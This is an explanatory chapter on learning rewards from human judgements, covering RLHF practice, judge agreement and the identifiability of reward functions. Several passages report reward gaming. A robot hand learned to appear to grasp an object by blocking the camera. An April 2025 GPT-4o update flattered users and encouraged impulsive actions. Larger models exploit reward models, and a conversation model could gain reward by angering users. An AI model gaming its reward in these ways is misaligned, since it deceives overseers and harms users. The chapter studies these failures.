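"Backroll" is the speed at which the robot's body rotates backwards. The code multiplies everything else by it, so a robot that jumps without turning gets no reward, and one that rotates forwards normally gets a negative reward. "Height" is the height of the body, and it makes rotation in the air get more reward than rotation near the ground. "Vel_act" is the power that the three joint motors put into the movement, which is large when the robot pushes off hard. The code calculates it by multiplying the force of each motor by the speed at which its joint is turning, then adding up the results. "Backslide" is the speed at which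 the robot travels backwards, and has the smallest weight.

Suppose the body rotates backwards at 4 units per second at a height of 1.5, with a vel_act of 2 and a backslide of 1. The reward is 4 × (1 + 0.45 + 0.2 + 0.05) = 6.8. The same rotation at a height of 0.2, with vel_act and backslide both at zero, gives a reward of 4 × 1.06 = 4.24.

The formula has no term for completing a turn, landing or looking graceful. It works because rewards add up over many steps. The speed of rotation sums to the total angle turned, so a robot that lands on its foot and flips again earns more than one that falls over after the first flip. A judge only has to recognise a good flip, whereas a designer has to see this in advance and choose the three weights.

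The hand-written reward produced backflips, but OpenAI describes them as a lot less elegant than those learned from comparisons. That judgement comes from the team that trained both robots, and it covers only one behaviour. Coding the reward by hand is also no longer the only alternative to learning it. In Sadikoglu and colleagues' system, a language model revises the code, although this method also depends on judging the whole behaviour.

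### The hand that only appeared to grasp

OpenAI reported one clear failure, with a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. People compared clips of its attempts, and the hand learned to stop between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp on the screen. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

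Telling whether a hand is holding something is surely easier than programming a hand to hold it, so in that sense the second assumption was correct. But the judges were looking at a flat, misleading picture. Judging a task is easier than doing it only if the judge can see what happened, and later work has studied judges who see only part of it. A reward model that predicted these judgements perfectly would still have rewarded the trick, and more comparisons from the same camera would not have helped. The hand did not need to intend to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever behaviour wins comparisons.

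The problem was easy to fix because the researchers noticed the trick and knew what a real grasp looks like. If they were judging machine code or a folded protein, they might not notice a trick. Recursive reward modelling could help, but only if the assistants can spot things that the people they help would miss.

### How developers train language models now

The method is now best known for training chatbots, where developers call it reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the standard sequence. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers, then train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, and finally use reinforcement learning to raise the score the reward model gives the language model's answers. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, trains the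 language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

Developers now use learned rewards alongside rewards that a machine can check. To build the model described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia first trained several specialist models, called teachers. The reasoning teacher was rewarded for correct answers and for code that passed tests, while the alignment teacher, which specialises in chat, learned mainly through RLHF, with some newly collected human preferences. Nvidia then trained a single model on feedback from all the teachers. The alignment teacher handled 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second, when it had the largest share. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) places RLHF before training on maths and code because RLHF makes answers less wordy and repetitive, leaving more room for reasoning within a fixed length.

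Reward models have also changed. Christiano and colleagues' networks only output a number. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia used a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about the answers before it scores them. Nvidia trained it on human comparisons, including votes from a public website where people compare chatbots, and on synthetic safety data. Nvidia cites several studies in which such models handled new cases better than traditional Bradley-Terry reward models.

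*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds that language models became more likely to exploit weaknesses in a reward model, especially a smaller one, as they grew larger, so Nvidia built a new reward model from the large model itself. This reward model can also follow written principles. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, Nvidia scored each answer by its average over several written criteria instead of an overall verdict, so learned and written rewards are no longer clearly separate.

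Some developers collect no new judgements. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented training recipe, uses an existing public reward model. It leaves out prompts that involve using tools or following complicated instructions, because the reward model's scores did not reliably reflect whether an answer met all the constraints. Other companies still pay people to compare answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's paid workers.

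OpenAI combines reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. In April 2025, it released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, trained with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it before the launch seemed to like it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

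OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user ratings had probably made the shift worse. It is unclear how much the ratings contributed on their own. The case is in one way more troubling than the robot hand, because users could read the full answers and still approved of some that were bad for them. A clearer view of the outcome would therefore not have solved the problem.

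### How often judges agree

People do not always give the same judgement twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and judged them again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when the first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight.

A person would repeat their choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68) if all pairs were equally hard and they picked the answer they usually favour 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. Even a reward model that captured this person's tastes perfectly could predict only 80% of their individual choices. The 68% figure comes from a small sample, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

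How often people agree depends heavily on what they are judging. In *TaP* (2025), agreement between people was close to 80% on 300 pairs of answers, about the same as in the summarisation study. Agreement between language models in that test was above 90%, though this may show only that the models share tendencies. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many ratings for each answer to open-ended questions, and for some pairs the raters split almost evenly across all the options. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), labels that language models produced with human guidance matched the original human labels for 87% of pairs with an uncontroversial answer and 77% of pairs that people might dispute.

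Reward models vary even more. *DualEval* (2026) tested two of them on pairs where people had chosen a clear winner, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Type of prompt | Number of pairs | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| General | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |

Both models did best on maths, where a program can often check the answer without a reward model. On general prompts, where developers most need a learned reward, the better model disagreed with people about 25% of the time and the public one about 40%.

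A model can still learn a good reward from judges who disagree this much, because random errors cancel out over many comparisons. If each judge independently picks the better of two clips 73% of the time, a majority of 25 judges will be right about 99% of the time. This helps explain how a few hundred imperfect comparisons could train a robot. But more judgements do not remove an error that the judges share, and 25 people watching the robot hand through the same camera could all have wrongly thought it was grasping the object.

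## How far judgements determine a reward

Even if judges shared no errors and answered every possible question, more than one reward function would fit their answers. Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions remain possible for each kind of data, and when the choice between them matters. Economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from what people buy or which jobs they take. They call it identification, and Rawat (2026) describes it in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* as the defining challenge of their work with such data.

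### The problem Ng and Russell posed

The study of this ambiguity began with demonstrations. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Ng and Russell assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally and that the reward depends only on the state. The present state's reward is then the same whatever the agent does next, so a policy is optimal if each of its actions leads to next states with at least as much expected value as any other action would. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives this condition from the definition of an optimal policy.

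In the coffee robot's kitchen, with γ = 0.5 and rewards attached to states, taking the hall is optimal if

reward in the hall + 0.5 × reward for a full cup ≥ reward for a spilled cup

The original numbers 0, 4 and 1 satisfy this, because 2 is more than 1. The numbers 5, −1 and −3 also satisfy it, although they give a positive reward only for standing in the hall. So do 0, 0 and 0, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and therefore fits any behaviour.

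The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes how Ng and Russell chose among reward functions that fit the data equally well. They turned the task into an optimisation problem, in which the algorithm looks for a reward function that clearly separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. This gives a usable answer, but the algorithm's criterion, not the data, determines which candidate is chosen. Skalse and colleagues instead describe the whole set of candidates, without adding conditions to narrow it down to one.

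### Data sources as functions

They treat a source of data as a function, f, that takes a reward function and returns the data a person with that reward would produce, such as an optimal policy or the probability of each answer to each comparison. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of this data can distinguish R₁ from R₂. The function therefore sorts all reward functions into groups whose members produce identical data. An algorithm that fits unlimited data perfectly will find a member of the true reward's group, but which member depends on the algorithm.

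A use of the reward is also a function, g, whose output might be the best policy or a ranking of all policies. The use tolerates the ambiguity of the source if g(R₁) = g(R₂) whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), meaning that rewards the data cannot distinguish always give the same output.

Suppose the coffee robot has a third route, through the garden. If it always acts optimally and takes the hall, its behaviour is consistent with every reward function that ranks the hall first, whether the garden comes second or last. Any of these reward functions is enough to identify the best route, but the robot's choice doesn't determine how the other two rank.

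In this framework, if g can be computed from f, then any change to the reward that leaves f the same also leaves g the same. An algorithm that first reduces its data to a summary therefore can't later recover information about the reward that the summary left out.

### Potential shaping

Skalse and colleagues describe each group by its invariances, the changes to a reward function that leave the data the same. The most important invariance is potential shaping.

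Picture an agent that can exit at once for a reward of 8, or go to a middle state for 0 and from there to the end for 10. With γ = 0.9, the long route has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it beats the exit. Now assign each state a credit, written Φ (phi), and change every reward by the rule

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

States where the task ends must have a credit of 0. Suppose the middle state has a credit of 5 and the start has a credit of 0. The first step now earns 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the second earns 10 + 0 − 5 = 5. The return is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, and the exit still earns 8.

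Any other credit for the middle state would also have cancelled. The agent receives the credit when it arrives and loses it when it leaves, and the two amounts are equal after discounting. On a route of any length, only the starting state's credit doesn't cancel, so the return falls by that amount. A policy doesn't affect where the agent starts, so every policy's average return falls by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

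Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, recommended the rule as a safe way to add rewards for progress, and traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that break it. The bonus that made an agent walk in circles in the key-and-door game also breaks the rule. If the designer had used credits for squares instead, a full lap would have earned zero at γ = 1, and a slightly negative total at a lower γ with positive credits. *Reward Shaping*, a chapter of lecture notes, traces the idea back to work by Porteus in 1975.

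Many agents keep a running estimate of how much return each action will bring. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that an agent learning from shaped rewards makes the same updates as one that learns from the original rewards but starts with the credits as its estimates. The credits therefore act as a first guess about how promising each state is, and a good guess speeds up learning. So reward functions in the same class can rank policies identically and still differ in how easily an agent learns from them.

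Shaping changes the reward for each step, so it can change how a judge compares short clips. Under the original rewards, a clip of the last step is worth 10 and a clip of the exit is worth 8, so a Bradley-Terry judge with a sensitivity of 1 picks the last step 88% of the time. Under the shaped rewards, the last step is worth 5 and the exit is still worth 8, so the judge picks the last step only 5% of the time. A judge who sees only whole trajectories from the start compares 9 with 8 under either set of rewards.

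### Redistribution, scaling and masking

The second kind of change, redistribution over next states, matters when an action's outcome involves chance. It alters the rewards for the possible outcomes but keeps their average. On the wet hall floor, the robot delivers the cup one time in four and drops it three times in four. Rewards of 4 for delivering it and 0 for dropping it average 1. Rewards of −5 for delivering it and 3 for dropping it also average 0.25 × (−5) + 0.75 × 3 = 1. Under the second pair, dropping the cup earns more than delivering it, yet the robot behaves the same way under both, because it chooses only whether to enter the hall and can't control whether it slips.

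Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Doubling the rewards in the chain makes them 0, 20 and 16. The returns become 18 and 16, so the long route still has the higher return.

Masking lets the reward for certain steps take any value. It usually applies to steps that are impossible, such as jumping from the kitchen to the table, or to steps that the agent can never reach from its starting states. Data from the environment cannot determine those rewards, and no policy in that environment collects them.

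### What each source determines

The table gives results for unlimited data from a judge or demonstrator who fits the assumed model exactly, including its sensitivity. "Noiseless" means the judge always picks the option with the higher return. A lottery is a gamble over whole trajectories, such as an even chance of getting the best trajectory or the worst.

| Data | What remains undetermined | Enough to find the optimal policies? | Enough to rank all policies? |
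|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes | Yes |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Shaping with no credit at the start; unreachable steps | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal credit at every start; unreachable steps | Yes | Yes |
| Choices between lotteries | As in the row above, plus scale | Yes | Yes |
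| Noisily rational behaviour | Shaping; redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes | Rarely |
| Noiseless comparisons | Scale at least, and often more | Not always | Not always |

Among the sources that still yield an optimal policy, optimal behaviour narrows down the reward function least. We can build another reward function that fits by choosing any value for each state, giving the optimal actions rewards that achieve that value, and giving every other action a reward too low to reach it. In the chain, suppose we choose values of 100 for the start and 50 for the middle. The second step must then earn 50 and the first 100 − 0.9 × 50 = 55, while the exit can earn anything below 100, including −1,000. Skalse and Abate prove that optimal behaviour generally does not determine the order of all policies. It does so for every reward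 only when the environment has a single state and two actions.

This result also assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least some of the time. If an action it never takes could be as good as the one it does take, the zero reward fits again, as it did for Ng and Russell. Recorded trajectories determine the reward even less, because they don't show what the demonstrator would do in states it never visits. Rewards in those states can vary widely, provided they don't make it worthwhile to leave the observed path.

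A noisily rational demonstrator takes better actions more often than worse ones, and makes fewer mistakes when they would lose more return. In one standard version, called Boltzmann-rational, the probability of an action grows exponentially with the return it leads to, assuming optimal choices afterwards. In the chain, with a sensitivity of 1, this demonstrator takes the long route 73% of the time. Since ln(0.73 / 0.27) is about 1, an observer can infer that the long route's return is about 1 higher than the exit's. The observer can't tell from the behaviour whether the long route's return of 9 comes from rewards of 0 and then 10 or 4.5 and then 5.

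Econometricians reached much the same result earlier. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that, under the field's standard model of repeated choices, the choices determine the rewards up to one free credit per state. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that this model is mathematically equivalent to another common version of noisy rationality, in which the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. Econometricians usually remove the free credit by assuming a value for the reward of one action in every state. This assumed reward is called the anchor. In a classic study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is the cost of a new engine.

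The chain shows how anchoring works. Behaviour reveals only that the long route is worth 1 more than the exit. Somebody who already knows that the exit earns 8 and the last step earns 10 can work out that the long route is worth 9. The last step contributes 0.9 × 10 = 9 of that, so the first step must earn 0. Kang describes anchoring as a normalisation that leaves the model free to represent any preferences. But if the anchor's value is only a convention, the other rewards depend on that convention too.

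Exact returns of whole trajectories determine the totals, 9 and 8, but not the reward of each step. Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories determine only the difference of 1, so the totals could also be 6 and 5. Comparisons of clips reveal far more, because in theory a judge could compare a single step with an empty clip, which has a return of 0. If the judge prefers the step 88% of the time, its reward is ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2. Repeating this comparison for other steps would determine the reward of every step that can happen.

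Exact returns rule out redistribution, because the judge sees which outcome occurred, but they don't rule out shaping, whereas the expected return of each action in each state rules out shaping but not redistribution. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources that complement each other in this way always reduces the ambiguity. They add that most common sources leave similar ambiguities when the data come from one environment, and that data from several environments could help more.

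### Why a judge's mistakes can be informative

Noisy comparisons determine more about a reward than noiseless ones. Suppose a coffee delivery can end with a full cup, a half-full cup or a broken cup. One person values these at 10, 6 and 0, and another at 10, 2 and 0. If neither makes mistakes, they give the same answer to every comparison.

Suppose the robot can choose between a safe route that always delivers half a cup and a risky one that delivers a full cup half the time and breaks it otherwise. The risky route is worth 5 on average to both people. The robot should take the safe route for the first person, who values half a cup at 6, and the risky route for the second, who values it at 2. An algorithm given only their rankings can't determine which route to take. If nothing in the environment happened by chance, the ranking would be enough to find the best policy, because the agent could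 aim for the top-ranked outcome.

The two people differ in how often they make mistakes. If both have a sensitivity of 0.25, the first person chooses the full cup over the half-full cup 73% of the time and the second 88% of the time, because the gap between the cups is twice as large for the second person. How often people choose the worse option therefore reveals how much worse it is. This works only if the chance of a mistake depends on the gap. A judge who pressed the wrong key one time in twenty, however large the gap, would choose the better option 95% of the time for every pair, which would reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

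Choices between lotteries reveal the same information even when people make no mistakes. If each person can choose between a half-full cup for certain and a gamble between a full cup and a broken one, the first will take the gamble once the chance of a full cup exceeds 60%, and the second once it exceeds 20%. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used this method to define utility, and it determines returns up to their zero point and scale.

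Rankings can sometimes determine the sizes of rewards too, because returns are sums of discounted rewards. For example, suppose an agent can repeatedly press two buttons, with rewards of 1 and 1.9. At γ = 0.9, pressing the first button twice gives 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so a noiseless judge rates this equal to one press of the second. Only rewards in the ratio 1 to 1.9 produce that tie, so it determines the rewards except for their scale. If instead a single step earns a reward and everything after it earns 0, the ranking is the same whether that reward is 1 or 1,000. Skalse and colleagues prove that noiseless comparisons of clips always fall between these two cases. They have only a partial answer for whole trajectories.

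### When two rewards rank all policies alike

Researchers mostly learn a reward so they can train agents on it. Training may not find the optimal policy, so it is safer if the learned reward ranks every policy correctly, including mediocre ones. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) first proved the central theorem that, in a given environment with a given discount factor, two reward functions put all policies in the same order if and only if they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution over next states and positive scaling.

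Shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's expected return, redistribution leaves every expected return unchanged, and scaling multiplies them all by the same positive number, so all three preserve the order of the policies. It is harder to show that no other change to the reward preserves that order.

A related result in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) is that a reward designers add to a task is harmless for every possible task in an environment exactly when all policies are optimal under the added reward alone. In the chain, shaping added 4.5 to the first step, −5 to the second and 0 to the exit. On their own, these give the long route 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0 and the exit 0. Every policy is therefore optimal under the added reward, as it is under the zero reward that troubled Ng and Russell.

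Comparing two reward functions number by number is therefore misleading. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot and the order of policies not at all, while multiplying tiny rewards by −1 barely changes the numbers and reverses the order. Skalse and Abate put rewards into a standard form first. For any fixed policy, they work out the value V of each state, meaning the expected return from there, and replace each reward with

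expected reward + γ × V(next state) − V(present state)

where the value of the next state is also an average if the outcome is uncertain. Take the policy of following the long route. Under the original rewards, the start is worth 9 and the middle 10. The first step becomes 0 + 9 − 9 = 0, the second 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, and the exit 8 + 0 − 9 = −1. Under the shaped rewards, the start is worth 9 and the middle 5, and the results are again 0, 0 and −1. The doubled rewards give 0, 0 and −2, so a last step divides everything by its overall size. After that, all three versions are identical.

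*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) uses the freedom within a class by searching through the shaped versions of a reward function for one that people can understand more easily. This partly answers the complaint that learned rewards are black boxes, since an obscure reward function may have a more readable equivalent.

The theorem also supports the main argument that the ambiguity is harmless. Noisily rational behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution, neither of which affects the order of policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states that an algorithm that models such a demonstrator correctly is guaranteed to learn a reward that orders policies as the true reward does. The same holds for noisy comparisons and for lotteries. Skalse and Abate conclude that the ambiguity of the noisily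 rational models "is unproblematic".

They attach two conditions to that conclusion. The demonstrator must behave as the model assumes, which they consider unrealistic, and the agent must use the reward in the environment where the algorithm learned it. Later sections cover the problems each condition raises. But even when both conditions hold, the way researchers collect comparisons can prevent the result from applying.

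### Limited data

The proofs use exact probabilities, but a finite number of human answers gives only estimates of them. The size of the reward gap is hardest to estimate when one option is much better, because the judge then rarely picks the worse one. A Bradley-Terry judge with a sensitivity of 1 picks the worse option 0.67% of the time when its reward is 5 points lower and 0.25% of the time when it is 6 points lower. By a rough calculation, it would take about 1,000 answers on that pair to tell the two cases apart.

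If judges also answer at random one time in ten, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the rates become 5.6% and 5.2%, and the number of answers needed rises to about 14,000. Their simulated robots learned from 700 comparisons in total. An algorithm can do better by comparing options that are close in value and adding up the gaps, and a neural network combines what it learns from similar clips. Still, telling 10, 6, 0 from 10, 2, 0 depends on how often judges err, which is hard to estimate from a small dataset. Skalse and colleagues leave open how much a dataset of a given size can determine.

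### Clips of equal length

The strongest result in the table relies on comparing a step with an empty clip, which no one shows to human judges. Christiano and colleagues used clips of equal length, so adding the same constant to every step's reward raises both clips' totals equally and changes no prediction. The data therefore leave this one constant undetermined.

In a task that never ends, the freedom to add a constant to the reward is harmless because adding one is a form of potential shaping. At γ = 0.9, for example, a credit of −10 for every state adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 to the reward at every step. But shaping requires a credit of 0 in states where the task ends. If an agent can end its task early, adding a constant to every step is no longer shaping and can change which policy is best.

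Subtracting 2 from every reward in the chain gives −2 for the first step, 8 for the last step and 6 for the exit. Comparisons between single steps don't change, because the differences between their rewards are the same. But the long route's return is now −2 + 0.9 × 8 = 5.2, so the agent takes the exit. Adding a constant can cause the opposite mistake. If the exit's true reward were 9.5, the exit would be the right choice, but adding 1 to every reward would raise its return to 10.5 and the long route's to 10.9.

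Knox's robot that has to reach a goal square is an extreme case. Its reward is −1 at every step, so all clips of equal length from before it reaches the goal are tied. A reward model trained on those ties could assign −1, 0 or 1 to each step, and at 1 per step the robot would earn the most reward by never reaching the goal. People watching the clips might well prefer those in which the robot heads towards the goal, but they would then be judging progress, which the Bradley-Terry model of summed rewards does not include.

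To get round the problem, researchers can make every episode the same length, so that the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return. They can also anchor the reward by fixing the value of some familiar event, or ask people to compare clips of different lengths. In the chain, a judge with a sensitivity of 1, who discounts as the agent does, would prefer the long route to the exit 73% of the time under the original rewards but only 31% of the time with 2 subtracted from each step. But people would have to judge how much a clip's length should count, which is harder than spotting the clip where better things happen. Skalse and colleagues list limits on clip length among the cases they have not worked out.

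### A free constant for every prompt

The same ambiguity arises with language models. People usually compare two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the scores of all answers to that prompt leaves every Bradley-Terry prediction unchanged, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

This is more freedom than the table allows for whole trajectories, because Skalse and colleagues' judge can compare trajectories from different starting states, which forces the credit to be the same at every start. If labellers never compare an answer about tax law with a poem, nothing in their judgements links the two scales.

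In ordinary training, these constants don't change which policy is best. The model doesn't choose its prompts, so a prompt's constant adds the same amount to the expected reward of every policy. Direct preference optimisation relies on a similar cancellation. It expresses the reward in terms of the language model's probabilities plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared.

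The constants do matter when developers compare scores across prompts. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to one prompt at 2 and 1, and two answers to another prompt at 7 and 6. In each pair, it predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. A developer who kept only answers scoring above 3 would keep both answers to the second prompt and neither to the first, although the comparisons provide no evidence that the second pair is better. Ratings on a common scale could make scores comparable across prompts if people used the scale consistently. Developers could also anchor the scores, for example by scoring a blank answer 0 for every prompt, but the scores would then be comparable only if a blank answer were equally bad for every prompt.

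Long conversations raise the same problem as early endings did for robots, because each reply influences what the user writes next. Suppose people compare single replies to the same conversation so far, and the reward model adds 5 to every reply to an angry user. The comparisons cannot correct this error, since both replies in each pair get the extra 5. A model trained to maximise the total reward over a whole conversation could then gain by making users angry. If people instead compared whole conversations that began with the same prompt, and the user became angry in only one of them, the extra points would raise only that conversation's total, so the comparisons could correct the error.

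## Why judgements alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

The identifiability results assume that an observer knows how a person's goal leads to their choices, for instance through the Bradley-Terry formula. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that an observer without this knowledge cannot rule out any reward function from behaviour alone. They also argued that a preference for simple explanations, which settles many similar questions in science, does not identify the person's reward function.

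They divide a person into two parts. The reward function R is what the person wants. The planner p is everything that turns wanting into acting, including good reasoning, false beliefs, forgetfulness and bias. Formally, a planner is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy π:

p(R) = π

A planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy form a compatible pair. Different pairs can produce the same policy, just as 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 both equal 12, so the policy alone does not identify the pair.

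Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. More data cannot help, because the observer can already predict everything the person will do.

### A lost game of chess

The quickest checkmate in chess comes on Black's second move, after White has advanced two pawns that protect the king. Suppose a beginner playing White loses this way. She probably wanted to win and overlooked the attack by Black's queen. On this reading, her reward function gives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and her planner searches no further than her own next move.

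Armstrong and Mindermann describe three other pairs that fit any policy, and a fourth that reverses the sensible reading. The table applies them to the beginner. Its last column shows what a machine would do in her place if it learned the reward function and maximised it competently.

| Reading | Reward function | What the machine would do |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to win, overlooks threats | 1 for a win, −1 for a loss | Try to win |
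| Perfectly rational | 1 for each move she makes, 0 for any other | Play the same losing moves |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 for each move she makes, 0 for any other | Play anything except her moves |
| No goal, only a fixed habit | 0 for everything | Play any moves at all |
| Wants to lose, plans backwards | −1 for a win, 1 for a loss | Try to lose |

The perfectly rational player picks the move with the highest immediate reward, and only the move she made earns 1. The perfectly anti-rational player picks the move with the lowest reward, which is also the one she made. The player with a fixed habit would make the same moves whatever her reward function was. The player who plans backwards wants to lose, but given any goal, she does what the beginner in the sensible reading would do given the opposite goal, so she plays like a weak player trying to win.

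Watching her play a thousand more games would not help, because "her moves" already includes the move she would make in every position. If she began to win, the absurd reward functions would reward or punish her winning moves.

The general theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

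The possible harm is large. Suppose a machine must choose between two moves for her, one worth 1 and the other −1, without knowing which is which. The wrong move leaves her 2 worse off than the right one. Tossing a coin leaves her 1 worse off on average, and no other rule guarantees a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result: for any policy the machine follows, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose. The ambiguity that remains under a correct model of a noisily rational judge is much milder, because it never makes losing look better than winning.

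### Why simplicity does not help

The absurd readings look contrived, but they are simple by the measure Armstrong and Mindermann use, which is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair. Occam's razor, scientists' usual preference for simpler explanations over contrived ones, therefore does not easily rule them out.

The shortest program for any compatible pair can produce the beginner's policy by applying its planner to its reward function. A few more lines turn that policy into the fixed-habit reading, in which the planner plays the policy whatever the reward, and the reward is 0. A few different lines give the perfectly rational reading, in which the reward is 1 for the move the policy makes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the move with the highest reward. Adding two minus signs to the rational reading makes the player perfectly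 anti-rational.

Suppose the shortest program that produces a compatible pair is 10,000 bits long and the extra lines take 100 bits. Each of these absurd pairs then takes at most 10,100 bits. The sensible pair takes at least 10,000, so it is at most 100 bits shorter than any of them and could be much longer.

The same approach shows that comparing the simplicity of explanations does not distinguish wanting to win from wanting to lose. A program that gives 1 for winning and picks the highest score is about as long as one that gives 1 for losing and picks the lowest. The second program also includes every detail of the beginner's weaknesses, so nobody can reject it for omitting them.

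Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem either. The fixed habit runs about as fast as the policy itself. The perfectly rational reading is slow if its planner checks all 20 legal first moves, but a planner that can read the reward function's code can skip that search.

These proofs depend on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair, which would make that pair the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as flipping a sign or finding the highest score take little code. Ordinary programming languages meet that condition, but there is no agreed general definition of "reasonable".

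### Where the proof stops

Occam's razor would reject the sensible pair only if it were more complicated than the absurd ones. The proofs show only that the absurd pairs are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is more complicated and give three informal arguments for this.

One argument is that a sensible pair has to contain a lot of information about bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The absurd pairs need none of this detail, because they treat every action as perfect or every action as equally bad.

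People also disagree about what counts as rational. Their assessments vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of the questions, so choosing one sensible pair adds information that the behaviour does not contain. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

These arguments make it plausible that the sensible pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. The beginner's policy covers an enormous number of chess positions, and the shortest way to describe it may well be that she wants to win, looks one move ahead and misses diagonal attacks. The fixed-habit reading would then need to include that description, derive her moves from it, and add that she makes those moves without any goal, so it would be slightly longer than the sensible reading. Under a common rule that halves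 a program's probability for every extra bit, a ten-bit difference would make the sensible reading about 1,000 times more likely.

This is a serious objection to the conjecture, but Occam's razor still could not separate the sensible reading from the one in which the beginner wants to lose, because the two would be about equally short. The shortest description of a person may also not divide into a planner and a reward function. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) proposes that people complete patterns they have learned from their society, and that acting rationally is one of those patterns. It argues that Occam's razor favours this theory over reward maximisation, which must assume both a mechanism for maximising and a utility function for every context. On that view, the reading with no goal is less absurd than it looks, although the beginner's habits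 would come from other people and would include the norm of playing to win.

### Judgements are also acts

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is about behaviour in general, but it also applies to the comparisons that most reward models learn from, because choosing the better of two clips is a kind of behaviour and people can make mistakes when they do it.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows this because it depends only on the product of the sensitivity β and the return. The judge in the kitchen example, with returns of 2 and 1 and a sensitivity of 1, picked the hall route over the carpet 73% of the time. A second judge, with returns of −2 and −1 and a sensitivity of −1, would also pick the hall route 73% of the time. This judge prefers the carpet but tends to pick the option they like less. No number of comparisons can distinguish the two judges, so researchers assume that β is positive. The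 assumption is easy to miss because it seems so natural, but without it a reward function and its negative would fit the data equally well.

Asking people what they want has the same problem. The essay *Normative assumptions* describes somebody who receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, says "I'm happy with my gift" after getting the sword, and says the opposite after getting the phone. The person may prefer the sword, but because statements are acts too, they fit equally well with someone who doesn't care about the gift and just likes saying those words in those situations.

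### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that reward learning needs normative assumptions, which favour one compatible pair over another that predicts the same behaviour. Observation cannot supply these assumptions, so *Normative assumptions* treats them as part of the definition of a person's reward function. People share many of them. For example, almost everyone agrees that letting a social security number affect a price is a mistake rather than a deeply held value.

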